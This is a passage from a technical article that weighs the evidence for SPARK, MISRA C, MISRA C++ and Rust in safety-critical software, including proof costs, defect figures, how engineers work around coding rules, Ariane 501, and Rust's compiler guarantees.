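| Integration tests | 1% | 1% | 1.0 |
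| Proof of the code | 4% | 5.5% | 1.4 |
| System validation tests | 9.5% | 21.5% | 2.3 |
| Acceptance tests | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.3 |

The two kinds of proof took 6.5% of the effort, or about 1.2 person-years. This doesn't include writing the Z specification, because Praxis would have written one anyway. A company that normally specifies its software in English would have to add that effort.

The figures also leave out most of the cost of training. The project spent only 1% of its effort on familiarising staff, but its proof engineers already had several years' experience of formal methods. Only one of them had used SPARK's proof tools before. King and colleagues don't think experience with those tools is necessary, but they do think proof in Z requires significant experience of the notation. Person-years also exclude the cost of licences and computers.

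### Did proof save money on SHOLIS?

Proof of the specification has the best ratio in the table, but it was also done first, when the most faults were left to find. A better comparison is with a second team that was writing test cases from the same specification at the same time. With similar effort, that team found 4 faults in the specification and the proof engineers found 50.

King and colleagues classify 32 faults that engineers found while proving when each operation could run. In ten cases, the proof itself didn't reveal the fault. The proof was fine, but the specification described the wrong behaviour, and the engineer noticed this while trying to understand the specification. A very careful reviewer might have noticed it too, although both teams had already reviewed the specification.

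The case for code proof is weaker. Code proof found more faults per unit of effort than unit testing, even though much of the unit testing came first, but most of these faults were run-time errors that could happen only in very unlikely circumstances. The unit and integration tests found faults that could have appeared in normal use, including some in two critical calculations where the SPARK tools couldn't account for rounding. King and colleagues had not analysed how severe the faults were, and they say 330 faults from one project are too few to be conclusive.

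The SHOLIS team did both the proofs and the unit tests, so the project shows what proof cost but can't show how much it would have saved. King and colleagues looked at a few other faults from unit testing and found that code proof would have caught them if it had been done first. A later project might therefore need less unit testing, but the SHOLIS team didn't try this.

The costs have also changed. In the mailing-list discussion *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, Ladkin (2016) points out that formal techniques have been used more effectively since SHOLIS. The later re-run of the SHOLIS proofs supports him, since it left far fewer for engineers to finish.

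### Did SPARK cut Lockheed's test costs by 80%?

About 80% of the core software in the mission computer of the C-130J, a Lockheed transport aircraft, is written in SPARK. To certify software at aviation's strictest level, developers must show through testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. This testing, called MC/DC, is expensive, and engineers may have to repeat much of it after correcting a fault. Finding a fault before testing can therefore save a lot of work.

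*Correctness By Construction* (Amey, 2002) gives a simplified version of one such fault. A function decided whether to ring an alarm bell in the cockpit for a warning, a caution or an advisory message. It set a result for warnings and advisories but not for cautions, so for a caution it returned whatever was in memory. The compiled program usually treated that value as "true", which was the right answer, so the function nearly always worked. Engineers failed to find the fault in a week of testing. After they converted the module to SPARK, flow analysis led them to it in 20 minutes.

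Amey, who worked for Praxis, explains how SPARK helped Lockheed cut its formal test costs by 80%. The figure comes from a Lockheed statement quoted in a Praxis brochure on the C-130J. Lockheed said testing "is being successfully conducted" for less than a fifth of the industry's normal cost. The tests were evidently still going on, and the quotation doesn't include a figure for the normal cost. Chapman's *Industrial Experience with SPARK* (2000) describes an 80% saving against a different baseline, the expected budget.

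Chapman, also from Praxis, says that SPARK "cannot take all the credit". Lockheed had a mature development process and formal requirements from which it could generate test cases directly. Before these tests, the company had used only flow analysis, so the saving isn't evidence about proof.

Lockheed's other claims have similar problems. It reported four times the productivity of earlier comparable programmes, then another fourfold gain on a smaller aircraft, the C-27J, which the brochure multiplies to get a sixteenfold improvement. But the C-27J project reused some of the existing code, and Lockheed said that programmers wrote SPARK at about the usual speed for Ada, so most of the gain must have come from other parts of the work. Neither Amey nor the brochure gives the hours or costs behind these ratios.

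### Does C have a hundred times as many errors as SPARK?

The British defence ministry had the C-130J's software independently analysed. According to Amey, SPARK code had 10% of the remaining errors of full Ada, and Ada had 10% of those of C. In a later newsgroup post by Amey, this became 100 times more errors in C than in SPARK. The post refers readers to German (2003), in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*, but German's figures show smaller differences:

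| Language | Average anomalies per 1,000 lines | Worst program | Best automatically generated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK | 4 | – | – |
| Ada | 25 | 50 | 4.8 |
| C | 26 to 167 | 500 | 12.5 |

On average, Ada had about six times as many anomalies as SPARK, and C had between 6.5 and 42 times as many. Amey's article came out before German's, so Amey's ratios may come from different data. The best generated Ada did almost as well as SPARK, which suggests that how a team produces its code can matter as much as the subset.

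German worked for QinetiQ, a defence technology company, and had no obvious stake in SPARK. But Daniels (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite?*, disputes how German used the data. Daniels led one of the teams that did the analysis, at Lloyd's Register. He says the "anomalies" ranged from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents. German himself says only about 1% had safety implications.

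Daniels also recalls that most of the software had not yet been through the checks that aviation certification requires, whereas Amey says regulators had already cleared it. If Daniels is right, the figures are weak evidence about errors in finished software. They also can't support German's claim that MC/DC testing makes no difference, which he based on similar anomaly rates in code at the two strictest levels.

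The worst C program came from a supplier that had never written safety-critical software and had used a single contractor. The certification authority's representative rejected it, and another company supplied a replacement. At the other extreme, SPARK's average comes from one program, the mission computer. Ellims (2019), in the same discussion, asks whether SPARK was better or its programmers were, and one program isn't enough to tell.

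Daniels is recalling work from more than twenty years earlier, but he was there. He accepts that the SPARK program had fewer anomalies than the average Ada program, which had fewer than the average C program, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the ratios.

### Why do the defect figures differ so much?

On his page *Correctness by Construction*, Anthony Hall, who developed Praxis's method with colleagues, gives it a far lower defect rate of fewer than 0.1 per 1,000 lines, with productivity of up to about 30 lines a day. The table compares this with the figures for SHOLIS and the C-130J.

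| | SHOLIS | C-130J mission computer | Praxis's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 27,000 lines of Ada | About 200,000 lines, including the backup software | Several projects |
| Lines per person-day | About 6 (calculated) | No figure, only "four times" earlier programmes | Up to about 30 |
| Defects per 1,000 lines | 12 (calculated) | 4 | Under 0.1 |
| What counts | Errors that could have reached the finished system | Anything from a dangerous fault to a spelling mistake | Defects in the finished software |
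| When people found them | During development | During independent analysis | After development |
| Comparison | Other stages of the same project | Other programs on the aircraft | None |
| Employer of the people reporting | Praxis, University of York | Praxis, QinetiQ, Lloyd's Register | Praxis |

The SHOLIS figure of 12 faults per 1,000 lines covers faults the team found and could correct, while Hall's figure covers faults that remain. A team that looks harder will report more faults and should leave fewer behind, so the high SHOLIS figure doesn't show that its software was worse.

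Hall's claim also covers a whole method, which includes careful requirements, formal specification and architectural design as well as SPARK. SPARK's effect is hard to separate from the rest in one of Praxis's best-known projects, the certificate authority for the smart-card operating system MULTOS. The authority issues the digital certificates that prevent people from forging cards and applications. Chapman reports that only about 30% of its software was in SPARK, with another 30% in full Ada, 30% in C++ and the rest in C and the database language SQL. A defect density for the whole system would therefore reflect Praxis's engineers and methods more than SPARK.

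### How much does a count of zero prove?

The most impressive result a project can report is no defects at all, but in a small program this proves less than it seems to. Suppose that defects occur independently at an average rate of `d` per 1,000 lines. In a simple Poisson model, the chance that a program of 10,000 lines has none is:

```text
P(no defects) = e^(-10 × d)
```

If `d` is 0.3, this chance is about 5%. At 95% confidence, a count of zero therefore rules out only rates above about 0.3 per 1,000 lines. To support Hall's figure of 0.1, a project would need about 30,000 lines without a defect.

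Slides from the consultancy Adelard quote McDermid and Kelly (2006), who describe about one fault per 1,000 lines as world class and fewer than 0.1 as exceptional. Finding no faults in 10,000 lines is good evidence that a program is better than world class by that standard, but it can't show that the program is exceptional.

The calculation also assumes that testing and early use reveal all of a program's defects. If they reveal only half, the upper limit doubles to 0.6. For example, testers reported no defects in Tokeneer, an access-control system of about 10,000 lines that Praxis built for the US National Security Agency. Other people found some after the code became public.

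According to Praxis High Integrity Systems' *Recent Results with Correctness by Construction and SPARK* (2005), interns learned SPARK and the company's method on a follow-up to the Tokeneer project in the summer of 2004. This is limited evidence that beginners can start quickly, and the interns had the company that developed SPARK to teach them. In the same slides, Praxis claims that the method's productivity and defect rates are at least as good as those reported for other disciplined approaches, but those figures come from other organisations, which may count lines and defects differently.

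### What does it cost to convert or analyse old code?

Chapman describes one SPARK project that went badly. A team building a control system at the strictest integrity level planned to generate Ada code from a design tool, test it, and then convert it to SPARK. Design and coding went quickly at first. But the tool made all the program's data global, which is bad practice in SPARK, and some of the code broke SPARK's rules. The team had to change its code late in the project, and the finished system did not meet its requirements. Chapman concludes that converting code afterwards is "ill-advised". He deserves credit for reporting the failure, but he gives no costs for it, so readers can't weigh it against the savings claimed for the successful projects.

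Nick (2014), an engineer, had a similar experience when he tried to prove existing Ada code. In *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, another mailing-list discussion, he says he had to write SPARK substitutes for the real code, add annotations and finish some of the proofs by hand. He found no functional defects, and he thinks writing the code in SPARK from the start would have been quicker.

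Both accounts were written before SPARK allowed most of the Ada features it allows now. NVIDIA's later conversion of C firmware to SPARK went more smoothly, but AdaCore published too little about it for anyone to calculate a cost per line.

For analysis without conversion, German gives an average of less than $13 million per military aircraft, or under 0.4% of its development cost. That covers about 500,000 lines of safety-critical code, at no more than $26 a line. German also says an engineer can formally verify only about five lines a day against a specification. At that rate, 500,000 lines would take 100,000 person-days, and $13 million would pay only $130 for each day. The quoted price must therefore be mostly for weaker kinds of analysis.

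### Does MISRA C save money?

No published figure seems to isolate what a project saved by following MISRA C, though claims about static analysis in general can easily be mistaken for one. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, repeats claims that static analysis reduces defects by a factor of six, detects 60% of the failures that would appear after release, and can remove more than 91% of errors. None of these figures is specific to MISRA C, and an analyser can find memory errors without checking any MISRA rules.

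The time needed to handle warnings is easier to estimate. At Hatton's rate of irrelevant warnings, one person would need about 930 hours, or six months of work, to review those in 100,000 lines of code written without regard to the rules, assuming two minutes per warning. Correcting the code, retesting it and documenting deviations would take longer. The time per warning also varies a great deal, as it did in the car project that exida described.

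### What would a fair comparison need?

None of these projects had a counterpart that did the same job without the subset. The customers were also unusually demanding. Britain's defence ministry required formal methods for SHOLIS, and the MULTOS authority needed the highest grade of a security scheme. Such customers will pay for careful specifications and experienced engineers, which should reduce defects in any language. Suppliers also choose which projects to write about and have little reason to publicise a failure.

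A fair trial would give the same specification to several teams of similar ability and assign the language or subset at random. One group might use full Ada, another SPARK with flow analysis only, and a third SPARK with flow analysis and completed proofs. This would separate the value of the proofs from that of the subset. For MISRA C, the trial would compare teams that follow the rules from the start with teams that use the same analyser without following the rules. The researchers would have to count the hours spent on training, annotations, warnings and failed attempts. Testers who don't know which method each team used should then test all the programs equally thoroughly and count defects by one definition. The trial would also have to cover several years of changes, because King and colleagues had no evidence yet of what it costs to maintain a proved program.

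Such a trial would be expensive, and no independent study of modern SPARK seems to come close to it. A company could more cheaply assign the method at random to similar modules within one product and publish the hours and defects for all of them, including any the team gave up trying to prove.

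## How do engineers work around the rules?

Engineers get around a rule in three main ways. They may break it openly, with a documented reason and someone else's consent (an approved exception). They may turn off the warning and tell nobody (an unapproved suppression). Or they may follow the wording of the rule but leave in place the danger it was meant to remove (empty compliance).

A reviewer can look up approved exceptions in the project's records and search the source code for suppressions. Code that follows a rule's wording but not its purpose is harder to find, because the checker reports nothing and there is no marker to search for.

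### What does MISRA accept as an exception?

For each deviation, MISRA asks for a record that identifies the guideline, describes when breaking it is acceptable, gives the reason and lists any precautions. The record must let a reviewer find every place in the code where the deviation applies. A designated technical authority must consent to it. The developer's convenience is never a good enough reason, but access to hardware, problems with code from outside the project, and better overall quality, such as faster code, can be, provided that safety and security don't suffer.

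Many deviations arise from the same few situations. A deviation permit describes one such situation in advance and sets conditions, so that later deviation records can refer to it. Customers, suppliers and MISRA itself can all write permits. *MISRA C:2012 permits* (Ward, 2021) announced a set from MISRA that covers hardware access and automatically generated code. MISRA warns that each project must still decide whether a published permit is acceptable.

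Customers and suppliers can also agree at the start of a project to change a guideline's category. They can make any guideline stricter, and they can drop an advisory one if they document why, but they can't weaken a required or mandatory one. Picking a few MISRA rules for a company standard, as Toyota reportedly did, therefore doesn't justify a claim of MISRA compliance.

MISRA uses the term "adopted code" for code from outside the project, such as device drivers, code from older products and the output of modelling tools. The project may be unable to change this code, so MISRA allows a less strict plan for it, but someone must still review every violation. Adopted code can also cause violations in the project's own files. In MISRA's example, a supplier's header file defines a macro that compares its argument with 0. The macro itself complies, but when a programmer uses it on a pointer,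 the resulting code breaks a rule.

At the end of the project, the supplier must give the customer:

- a plan showing which tool or manual review checks each guideline;
- a summary of compliance for each guideline;
- the approved permits and all deviation records.

The customer can also ask for evidence that the tools detect the violations they are supposed to. A false positive doesn't require a deviation, but a qualified person must approve a written explanation of why the warning is wrong.

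### Can an approved deviation be wrong?

MISRA's own sample deviation record contains a mistake. It describes an invented vehicle project in which a program multiplies two unsigned 16-bit numbers:

```c
prod = (uint32_t)qty * (uint32_t)time_step;  /* complies */
prod = qty * time_step;                      /* breaks Rule 10.6 */
```

The compiler turns the first line into a library call that takes up to 100 clock cycles and the second into a single instruction. According to the record, both lines always give the same result, so using the faster one carries no risk.

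This is incorrect. On this processor `int` has 32 bits, so in the second line C converts both numbers to signed `int` before multiplying them. If both are 50,000, the product is 2,500,000,000, which exceeds the largest signed 32-bit integer (2,147,483,647), and the overflow is undefined behaviour. In the first line the multiplication is unsigned, and the product always fits. The second line may well give the right answer with this compiler, but another compiler could remove a later test for larger values.

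Rule 10.6 is meant to stop programmers from misjudging the type C uses for a calculation, which is the mistake in the record. The permit could avoid the problem by also requiring that the largest possible product fit in an `int`.

A careful reviewer would also question the record's reason for rejecting the slower version. The result is due within 10 microseconds, but 100 cycles at the stated 25 MHz take only 4 microseconds, and the record doesn't explain what uses the other 6. Special comments in the program also turn off the checker for this line. Without a deviation record, they would be an unapproved suppression, so a reviewer should match each such comment to a record. In the sample, the code refers to deviation `R_00102`, but the record's number is `D_00102`.

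### What does empty compliance look like in C?

The following function contains three examples. It controls a tank with one inlet valve:

```c
void control_tank(uint16_t total, uint8_t mode)
{
    uint8_t level = (uint8_t)total;

    switch (mode) {
        case MODE_FILL: open_inlet();  break;
        case MODE_HOLD: close_inlet(); break;
        default:        /* no action */ break;
    }

    (void)send_level(level);
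}
```

The first example is the cast `(uint8_t)`, which converts `total` to an 8-bit number. A MISRA checker would otherwise report that the program stores a 16-bit value in a smaller variable, but it accepts the cast as a sign that the conversion is deliberate. An 8-bit variable holds only 0 to 255, and C keeps the remainder after division by 256, so a total of 300 becomes 44. C defines this result, so a tool that checks only for undefined behaviour won't report it. To follow the purpose of the rule, the programmer would test whether `total` exceeds 255 and treat a larger value as an error. For the equivalent conversion in SPARK, GNATprove would require a proof that the value fits.

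The empty `default` branch satisfies the rule that every `switch` must have a `default`, but the rule is meant to make programmers handle unexpected values. If a fault sets `mode` to 7, this function does nothing, and an open inlet stays open.

The last example is `(void)`, which discards the result of `send_level`. MISRA C requires a program to use the values that functions return, but accepts this cast as a sign that the programmer meant to ignore the value. That is reasonable when the result carries no useful information, but here it could indicate that the message was never sent. MISRA C's requirement to check error codes may not help, because a tool may not be able to identify which return values are error codes.

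Programmers can also make code more fragile while following a rule. To give a function a single exit, they often replace early returns with a flag:

```c
ok = self_test();
if (ok) { ok = read_pressure(&p); }
if (ok) { ok = set_flow(p); }
return ok;
```

If a maintainer adds `ok = write_log();` before the `return` without first testing the flag, the function reports success whenever the log entry succeeds, even if the self-test failed. With early returns, the function would have stopped at the failed test. A single exit is useful when a function must always release a resource before it ends, but this function has nothing to release. MISRA required a single exit in 2004 and made the rule advisory in 2012.

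AdaCore warns SPARK users against "pleasing the tools", which means changing a program only to get fewer messages. It advises them to justify the messages instead. This is good advice for MISRA C too, because a reviewer can question a written justification but may never notice an unnecessary cast.

### How can code escape SPARK's checks?

SPARK has several escape hatches, some of which leave little trace in GNATprove's results:

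| Escape hatch | What the results show | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| `pragma Assume`, which states a fact without proof | Checks that depend on it count as proved | A documented fact about hardware or outside code |
| `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which excludes code | The code is missing from the lists of analysed code | Code that needs a feature outside SPARK |
| `Skip_Proof`, which turns off proof for a subprogram or package | No messages about run-time errors or contracts | A last resort, if justifying individual messages is impractical |
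| `pragma Annotate`, which justifies a message | The check counts as "Justified" | A true check that the provers can't settle |
| A contract too weak to mean anything | The contract counts as proved | Code for which the project needs only the absence of run-time errors |
| `hide`, in older versions of SPARK | A warning that the tool ignored the hidden code | Code that needed a feature outside SPARK |

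An assumption can become false without changing GNATprove's result. In one of AdaCore's examples, a program counts clock ticks and assumes the counter never reaches its limit, because the device never runs long enough. A later product that runs longer may make the assumption false. Like a contradictory precondition, an impossible assumption lets the provers prove anything. Developers can have the compiler turn assumptions into run-time checks, so tests may catch a false one.

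A justification made with `pragma Annotate` is easier to find, but it can cover more than its author intended. If a programmer puts it after a loop, it applies to matching messages from the whole loop. Programmers must label each justification either "False_Positive", meaning the check can't fail, or "Intentional", meaning it can fail but the team doesn't consider that a bug. GNATprove treats both labels the same way, so a reviewer has to read them.

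When proved code calls excluded subprograms, GNATprove can list what its proofs assume about them. It doesn't yet list assumptions about unanalysed code that calls proved code. According to AdaCore's *Implementation Defined Annotations*, `Skip_Proof` on a subprogram or package also applies to everything defined inside it.

No option reliably detects a weak contract. AdaCore's *How to Write Subprogram Contracts* explains that contracts are optional, and that GNATprove generates default ones where the programmer writes none. A postcondition of `True` is easy to prove but does not constrain the result. Only someone who knows what the subprogram should do can judge whether its contract is strong enough.

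NVIDIA's *Unit Implementation* tells developers to first try the usual remedies for a failed proof. They may use a workaround only if GNATprove hasn't found a counterexample that shows the code is wrong. Each assumption or justified message needs an identifier and a written reason for peer review. Code excluded from SPARK must keep its run-time checks on by default. NVIDIA reserves the term "clean SPARK" for units without excluded code or justified messages.

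To pass the final check in NVIDIA's *Unit Verification*, a unit must produce no warnings, errors or check messages. Developers could meet this criterion by suppressing every message, so an acceptance check for code from an untrusted author also has to search for suppressions and other ways of bypassing the analysis.

### How often do real projects use exceptions?

Very few projects publish figures on how often their engineers work around the rules. The sample report in AdaCore's manual has 19 justified checks out of 2,025, or about 1%, but AdaCore doesn't link it to a named project. There seem to be no published counts of MISRA deviations in real products.

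The open-source project adacovex reports 724 proof obligations in its *Proof Records*, with none unproved and none manually justified. It also lists units that it excludes from SPARK and explains why, but someone who read only the totals would not know that part of the program was unproved.

### What went wrong on Ariane 501?

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch on 4 June 1996, partly because its engineers had approved an exception to the rules. The software that failed was written in Ada, not SPARK, and most of it came from Ariane 4. It ran in a unit that measured the rocket's position and movement.

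According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), software in the rocket's inertial reference unit converted a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity and was too large, so the conversion caused an error. The specification required the unit to shut down after any such error, and the backup unit, which ran the same software, had just failed for the same reason. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and turned the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

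The engineers had examined every operation that could cause an error of this kind and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the three values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was wrong for Ariane 5, which gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4.

Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to leave the variables unprotected. But the board found no justification for the decision in the source code, and the mass of other documents obscured it from outside reviewers. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, and the board found no sign that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against it. Under MISRA's present process, this would be adopted code, and someone would have to review the exception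 again for the new rocket.

The calculation wasn't needed during flight. It continued for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of an Ariane 4 feature for restarting an interrupted countdown, which engineers had used once, in 1989.

SPARK might not have prevented the failure. GNATprove would have required a proof that the number fitted into 16 bits, and the engineers could have obtained one by assuming Ariane 4's velocity limits. The assumption would at least have been in the code, where a reviewer could find it. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have been a surer safeguard, and the board concluded that it would have revealed the fault.

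### Can faulty code look verified?

A recent dispute about cryptographic software raises the same question about other proof tools. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, a company that promotes its code as formally verified. Nine were in unverified parts, including a bug that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software (2026), then reported three bugs in the verified part. Two were in the mathematical specification and one was in a proof that Cryspen's documentation described as complete.

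A second paper examines Hax, Cryspen's tool for translating part of the Rust language into F*, a language for machine-checked proofs. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, describes three weaknesses:

- The translation can change the meaning of code in ways that affect security.
- The proofs rely on some operations without any guarantee of what those operations do.
- Developers can use escape hatches to add unproved facts, which Kobeissi calls "specification gaming".

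Kobeissi demonstrates these weaknesses with five attacks on implementations of standard cryptographic algorithms. In each case, the Rust code had a security gap but still compiled, passed functional tests and went through Hax without a warning.

The demonstrations are evidence that bad code can get through Hax, but they don't measure how often it does. The paper is a preprint, and Kobeissi's firm has been in a public dispute with Cryspen for months. Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen before the paper appeared, saying in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that the company always explains to users what it has verified and what it assumes. Cryspen had nevertheless begun revising its documentation to make this clearer.

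These findings are not about SPARK, but GNATprove also translates programs before proving them, and `pragma Assume` also adds unproved facts. A buyer of SPARK code should therefore ask about the same weaknesses.

### Is the rule bad, or the process?

If several teams need the same exception for the same reason, the rule probably doesn't suit that kind of code. A permit may be enough, or the rule may need to change, as the single-exit rule did. MISRA has found a compelling case for deviating from only a few required guidelines, and it suggests that projects consider making many of the others mandatory.

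The process is the more likely cause of exceptions if one team has far more of them than others, if they pile up just before delivery, or if many records repeat the same vague reason. MISRA warns that checking late leads to rework that can easily introduce defects, as happened in the car project exida described.

Strict control of deviations can also encourage programmers to comply in form only. MISRA describes a contract under which most guidelines are mandatory and every deviation must fit a permit that the customer has approved. This prevents unreasonable deviations but can delay work if programmers need a new permit. In MISRA's sample record, approval takes four weeks, but a programmer can add a cast in seconds. If a manager also sets a target of zero deviations, programmers have even more reason to add the cast.

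## Do Rust and MISRA C++ improve on the older subsets?

C compilers accept code that breaks MISRA C's rules, so a separate checker has to find the violations, and programmers can silence it. MISRA C++:2023 works the same way for C++, a larger language. Rust, which had its first stable release in 2015, enforces many of the same restrictions in the compiler itself.

### What does MISRA C++:2023 change?

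MISRA's first C++ rules, from 2008, covered the 2003 version of the language. AUTOSAR, the carmakers' partnership, later published its own rules for C++14. MathWorks' *MISRA C++:2023 Rules and Directives* says the 2023 edition updates the 2008 rules, incorporates AUTOSAR's and targets C++17. It has 175 rules and 4 directives. The merger dropped some useful material, since AUTOSAR also gave recommendations on design, while MISRA's guidelines cover only implementation, according to All About Industries' *Safety-critical software*.

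Like MISRA C, the new edition labels each rule as decidable or undecidable, and as applying to one translation unit or the whole program. Checkers therefore have the same limits as they do for C, and Qt's *MISRA C++:2023 Guidelines* advises teams to add reviews and tests for the undecidable rules. Vendors' coverage figures also vary, as they do for C. MathWorks says Polyspace supports every rule, while Perforce's *MISRA C++:2023 Rule Enforcement* says Klocwork 2024.2 enforced 125 of the 175.

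The rules can't change how C++ handles references to memory. The following code is legal C++:

```cpp
std::vector<int> readings = {10, 20, 30};
int& first = readings[0];
readings.push_back(40);   // may move the values elsewhere
first = 0;                // may write to freed memory
```

A `vector` is an array that can grow. If it has no room for a fourth value, `push_back` copies the values to a larger block of memory and frees the old one, but `first` still refers to the old block. MISRA C++ forbids a program from using an object after its lifetime ends. To enforce this rule, a checker has to determine whether the array moved, which can depend on what happens at run time. The type of `first` doesn't specify how long the reference remains valid.

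Banks, who chairs the MISRA C working group, told eeNews Europe that many memory faults come from programmers taking shortcuts, not from flaws in C itself. But C and C++ compilers accept those shortcuts. AdaCore considers C++ written to MISRA's rules safer than ordinary C++ but still far behind Ada, SPARK and Rust on memory safety. AdaCore has a stake in the comparison, but the `vector` example supports its view.

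### What does the Rust compiler guarantee?

The Rust compiler rejects the equivalent program:

```rust
let mut readings = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &mut readings[0];
readings.push(40);        // rejected
*first = 0;
```

Rust's ownership rules, which inspired SPARK's, don't let the program change `readings` while `first` is still in use. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, explains that these rules give Rust programs memory safety and prevent data races, where one thread changes data while another is using it. The guarantee applies to safe Rust, all code outside blocks marked `unsafe`, and depends on the compiler and any unsafe code being correct.

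The guarantee doesn't cover overflow. The faulty `Average` function from the SPARK section compiles in Rust without complaint:

```rust
fn average(a: i32, b: i32) -> i32 {
    (a + b) / 2
}
```

If both arguments are 2,000,000,000, the result depends on the build settings. By default, a debug build panics, stopping the current thread or the whole program, while a release build lets the sum wrap around and returns -147,483,648. Rust defines both outcomes, so its compiler can't remove a later overflow check as a C compiler can. But the function still returns a wrong answer or none. Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for car software, turns overflow checks on in its release builds, according to its *Writing Rust Code incl. Coding Guidelines*.

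An array index outside the array's bounds also causes a panic. This prevents the program from corrupting memory, but stopping can be dangerous too. On Ariane 501, a Rust program that panicked would have been no better than the unit that shut down. S-CORE tells programmers to avoid panics by using functions that return an error value, but the caller must then handle the error sensibly.

Threads can also deadlock in safe Rust. The Safety-Critical Rust Consortium, an industry group set up through the Rust Foundation, compared the language with the car safety standard in its *ISO 26262 vs. Rust Gap Analysis*, which lists deadlock and priority inversion as problems engineers still have to manage. The Ravenscar profile's priority ceilings limit both on a single processor.

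The table compares what an engineer can conclude from a clean result in each case. The SPARK column assumes a complete proof at the silver level.

| Fault | MISRA C report | Safe Rust that compiles | SPARK proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an unset variable | Forbidden, but a tool may miss it | Impossible | Impossible |
| Using freed memory | Forbidden, but a tool may miss it | Impossible | Impossible |
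| Index outside an array | Forbidden, but a tool may miss it | Panics at run time | Impossible |
| Signed integer overflow | Forbidden, but a tool may miss it | Panics or wraps around | Impossible |
| Data race | Forbidden, but a tool may miss it | Impossible | Impossible |
| Deadlock | Forbidden, but a tool may miss it | Possible | Ceilings prevent deadlock over protected objects on one processor; tasks can still wait for each other's signals |
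| Running out of stack | Less likely, because recursion is forbidden | Possible | Possible |
| Wrong result | Possible | Possible | Possible, unless contracts specify the result |

Safe Rust therefore gives stronger evidence about memory errors and data races than a MISRA C report does, but weaker evidence about run-time errors than SPARK does. Unlike SPARK, Rust doesn't require contracts or loop invariants.

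### Which MISRA rules does Rust make unnecessary?

Addendum 6 to the 2025 edition of MISRA C assesses how the MISRA C guidelines apply to Rust. *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges* (Rozenau, 2025) describes the addendum as a step towards guidelines written for Rust. The article is on the website of Parasoft, which sells a MISRA checker.

Some of the MISRA C rules discussed earlier have no purpose in safe Rust, while others remain useful:

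- The compiler enforces the ban on reading unset variables, and the language has neither `goto` nor `++`.
- Every `match`, Rust's version of `switch`, must cover all possible values. A programmer can still satisfy the compiler with an empty branch for unexpected ones, as in the tank example.
- The conversion `total as u8` turns 300 into 44 without an error, just as the cast did in C. The alternative `u8::try_from(total)` returns an error that the program can handle.
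- Rust allows recursion, so a project that needs to limit stack use still has to restrict it.

Werner and Wübbeke (2026), in *Von Regelprüfung zu Spracherzwingung*, report a count for MISRA C++:2023, based on a master's thesis at Volkswagen's infotainment company and a German university. They judged 41 of the 179 guidelines irrelevant to Rust because they concern features found only in C++. For each of the other 138, they wrote a short Rust program that tried to break the rule, in one version with unsafe code and one without:

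| Result | Safe Rust | Unsafe Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler rejects the violation | 96 | 0 |
| Program detects it at run time | 4 | 0 |
| Partly enforced | 5 | 3 |
| Violation possible, so a tool or reviewer must find it | 33 | 72 |
| No violation possible | 0 | 63 |

The compiler thus enforced about 70% of the relevant guidelines in safe Rust. One short program per rule is a weak test, since the compiler might reject that program but accept another violation of the same rule. The slides sometimes label the standard MISRA C:2023, but most of their counts match the C++ edition.

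The fall from 96 to 0 makes unsafe Rust look worse than it is, because the researchers found 63 rules that even unsafe code couldn't break. More worryingly, they found no tool that could detect violations of 34 of the 72 rules that unsafe code could break.

An engineer whose team builds mobile robots estimated that the Rust compiler does about 90% of the checking that external tools used to do. *What does it take to ship Rust in safety-critical?* (LeVasseur, 2026) quotes this estimate from anonymous interviews for the Rust Project, which develops the language. It is one team's impression of its own workload, so it can't be compared directly with a percentage of rules.

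### How much does unsafe code weaken the guarantee?

Some jobs need operations the compiler can't check, such as following a raw pointer to a hardware register or calling a C function. Rust allows them only in code marked `unsafe`. This makes them easier to find than unsafe operations in C, where any line can follow a bad pointer. But finding the marked code isn't always enough:

```rust
fn reading(data: &[i32], i: usize) -> i32 {
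    // SAFETY: callers make sure that i is in range
    unsafe { *data.get_unchecked(i) }
}
```

The function reads an array element without checking the index. Any safe code can call it, and if a caller passes 5,000 for a ten-element array, the program reads memory outside the array. A reviewer who searches for `unsafe` will find the block but must then examine every caller. The programmer should have kept the check or warned callers by marking the whole function as unsafe.

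S-CORE's settings reject any unsafe block without a safety comment. The function above would pass, because the tool checks only that a comment exists, not whether it is true. A programmer can also switch off such a check with an `allow` attribute in the source, unless the project sets it to `forbid`. S-CORE's baseline and "strict/ASIL" configurations contain the same active checks at the same levels. A team that wants to use Rust as an acceptance gate would need stricter rules, such as forbidding unsafe code outside a few reviewed modules.

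Linux has already had a memory error in Rust code. In a 2026 talk reported by SoylentNews, kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman described one of the first Rust components in the kernel, which displays a QR code after a crash. The component received a buffer and its size but never checked the size, so it could overwrite other memory.

Measurements of how much unsafe code real projects contain are rough. Werner and Wübbeke say that about 20% of all crates (Rust's packages) use it, but a crate with one unsafe line counts the same as a crate full of them. Most programs also depend on many crates. If a program used ten chosen at random, the chance that at least one contained unsafe code would be about 89%.

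The proportion is higher in embedded software. Werner and Wübbeke give a figure of over 50% for two tools used to access hardware, but don't explain what they counted. They point out that Rust's guarantees are therefore strongest in application code and weakest near the hardware, where they consider the risk highest. Carmakers' adoption of Rust seems to follow the same pattern. *Uusi autosofta syntyy yhä useammin Rustilla*, an article in the Finnish trade magazine ETN, reports that drivers and operating systems remain in C and C++, while new application code increasingly uses Rust.

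### Can proof tools close the gap with SPARK?

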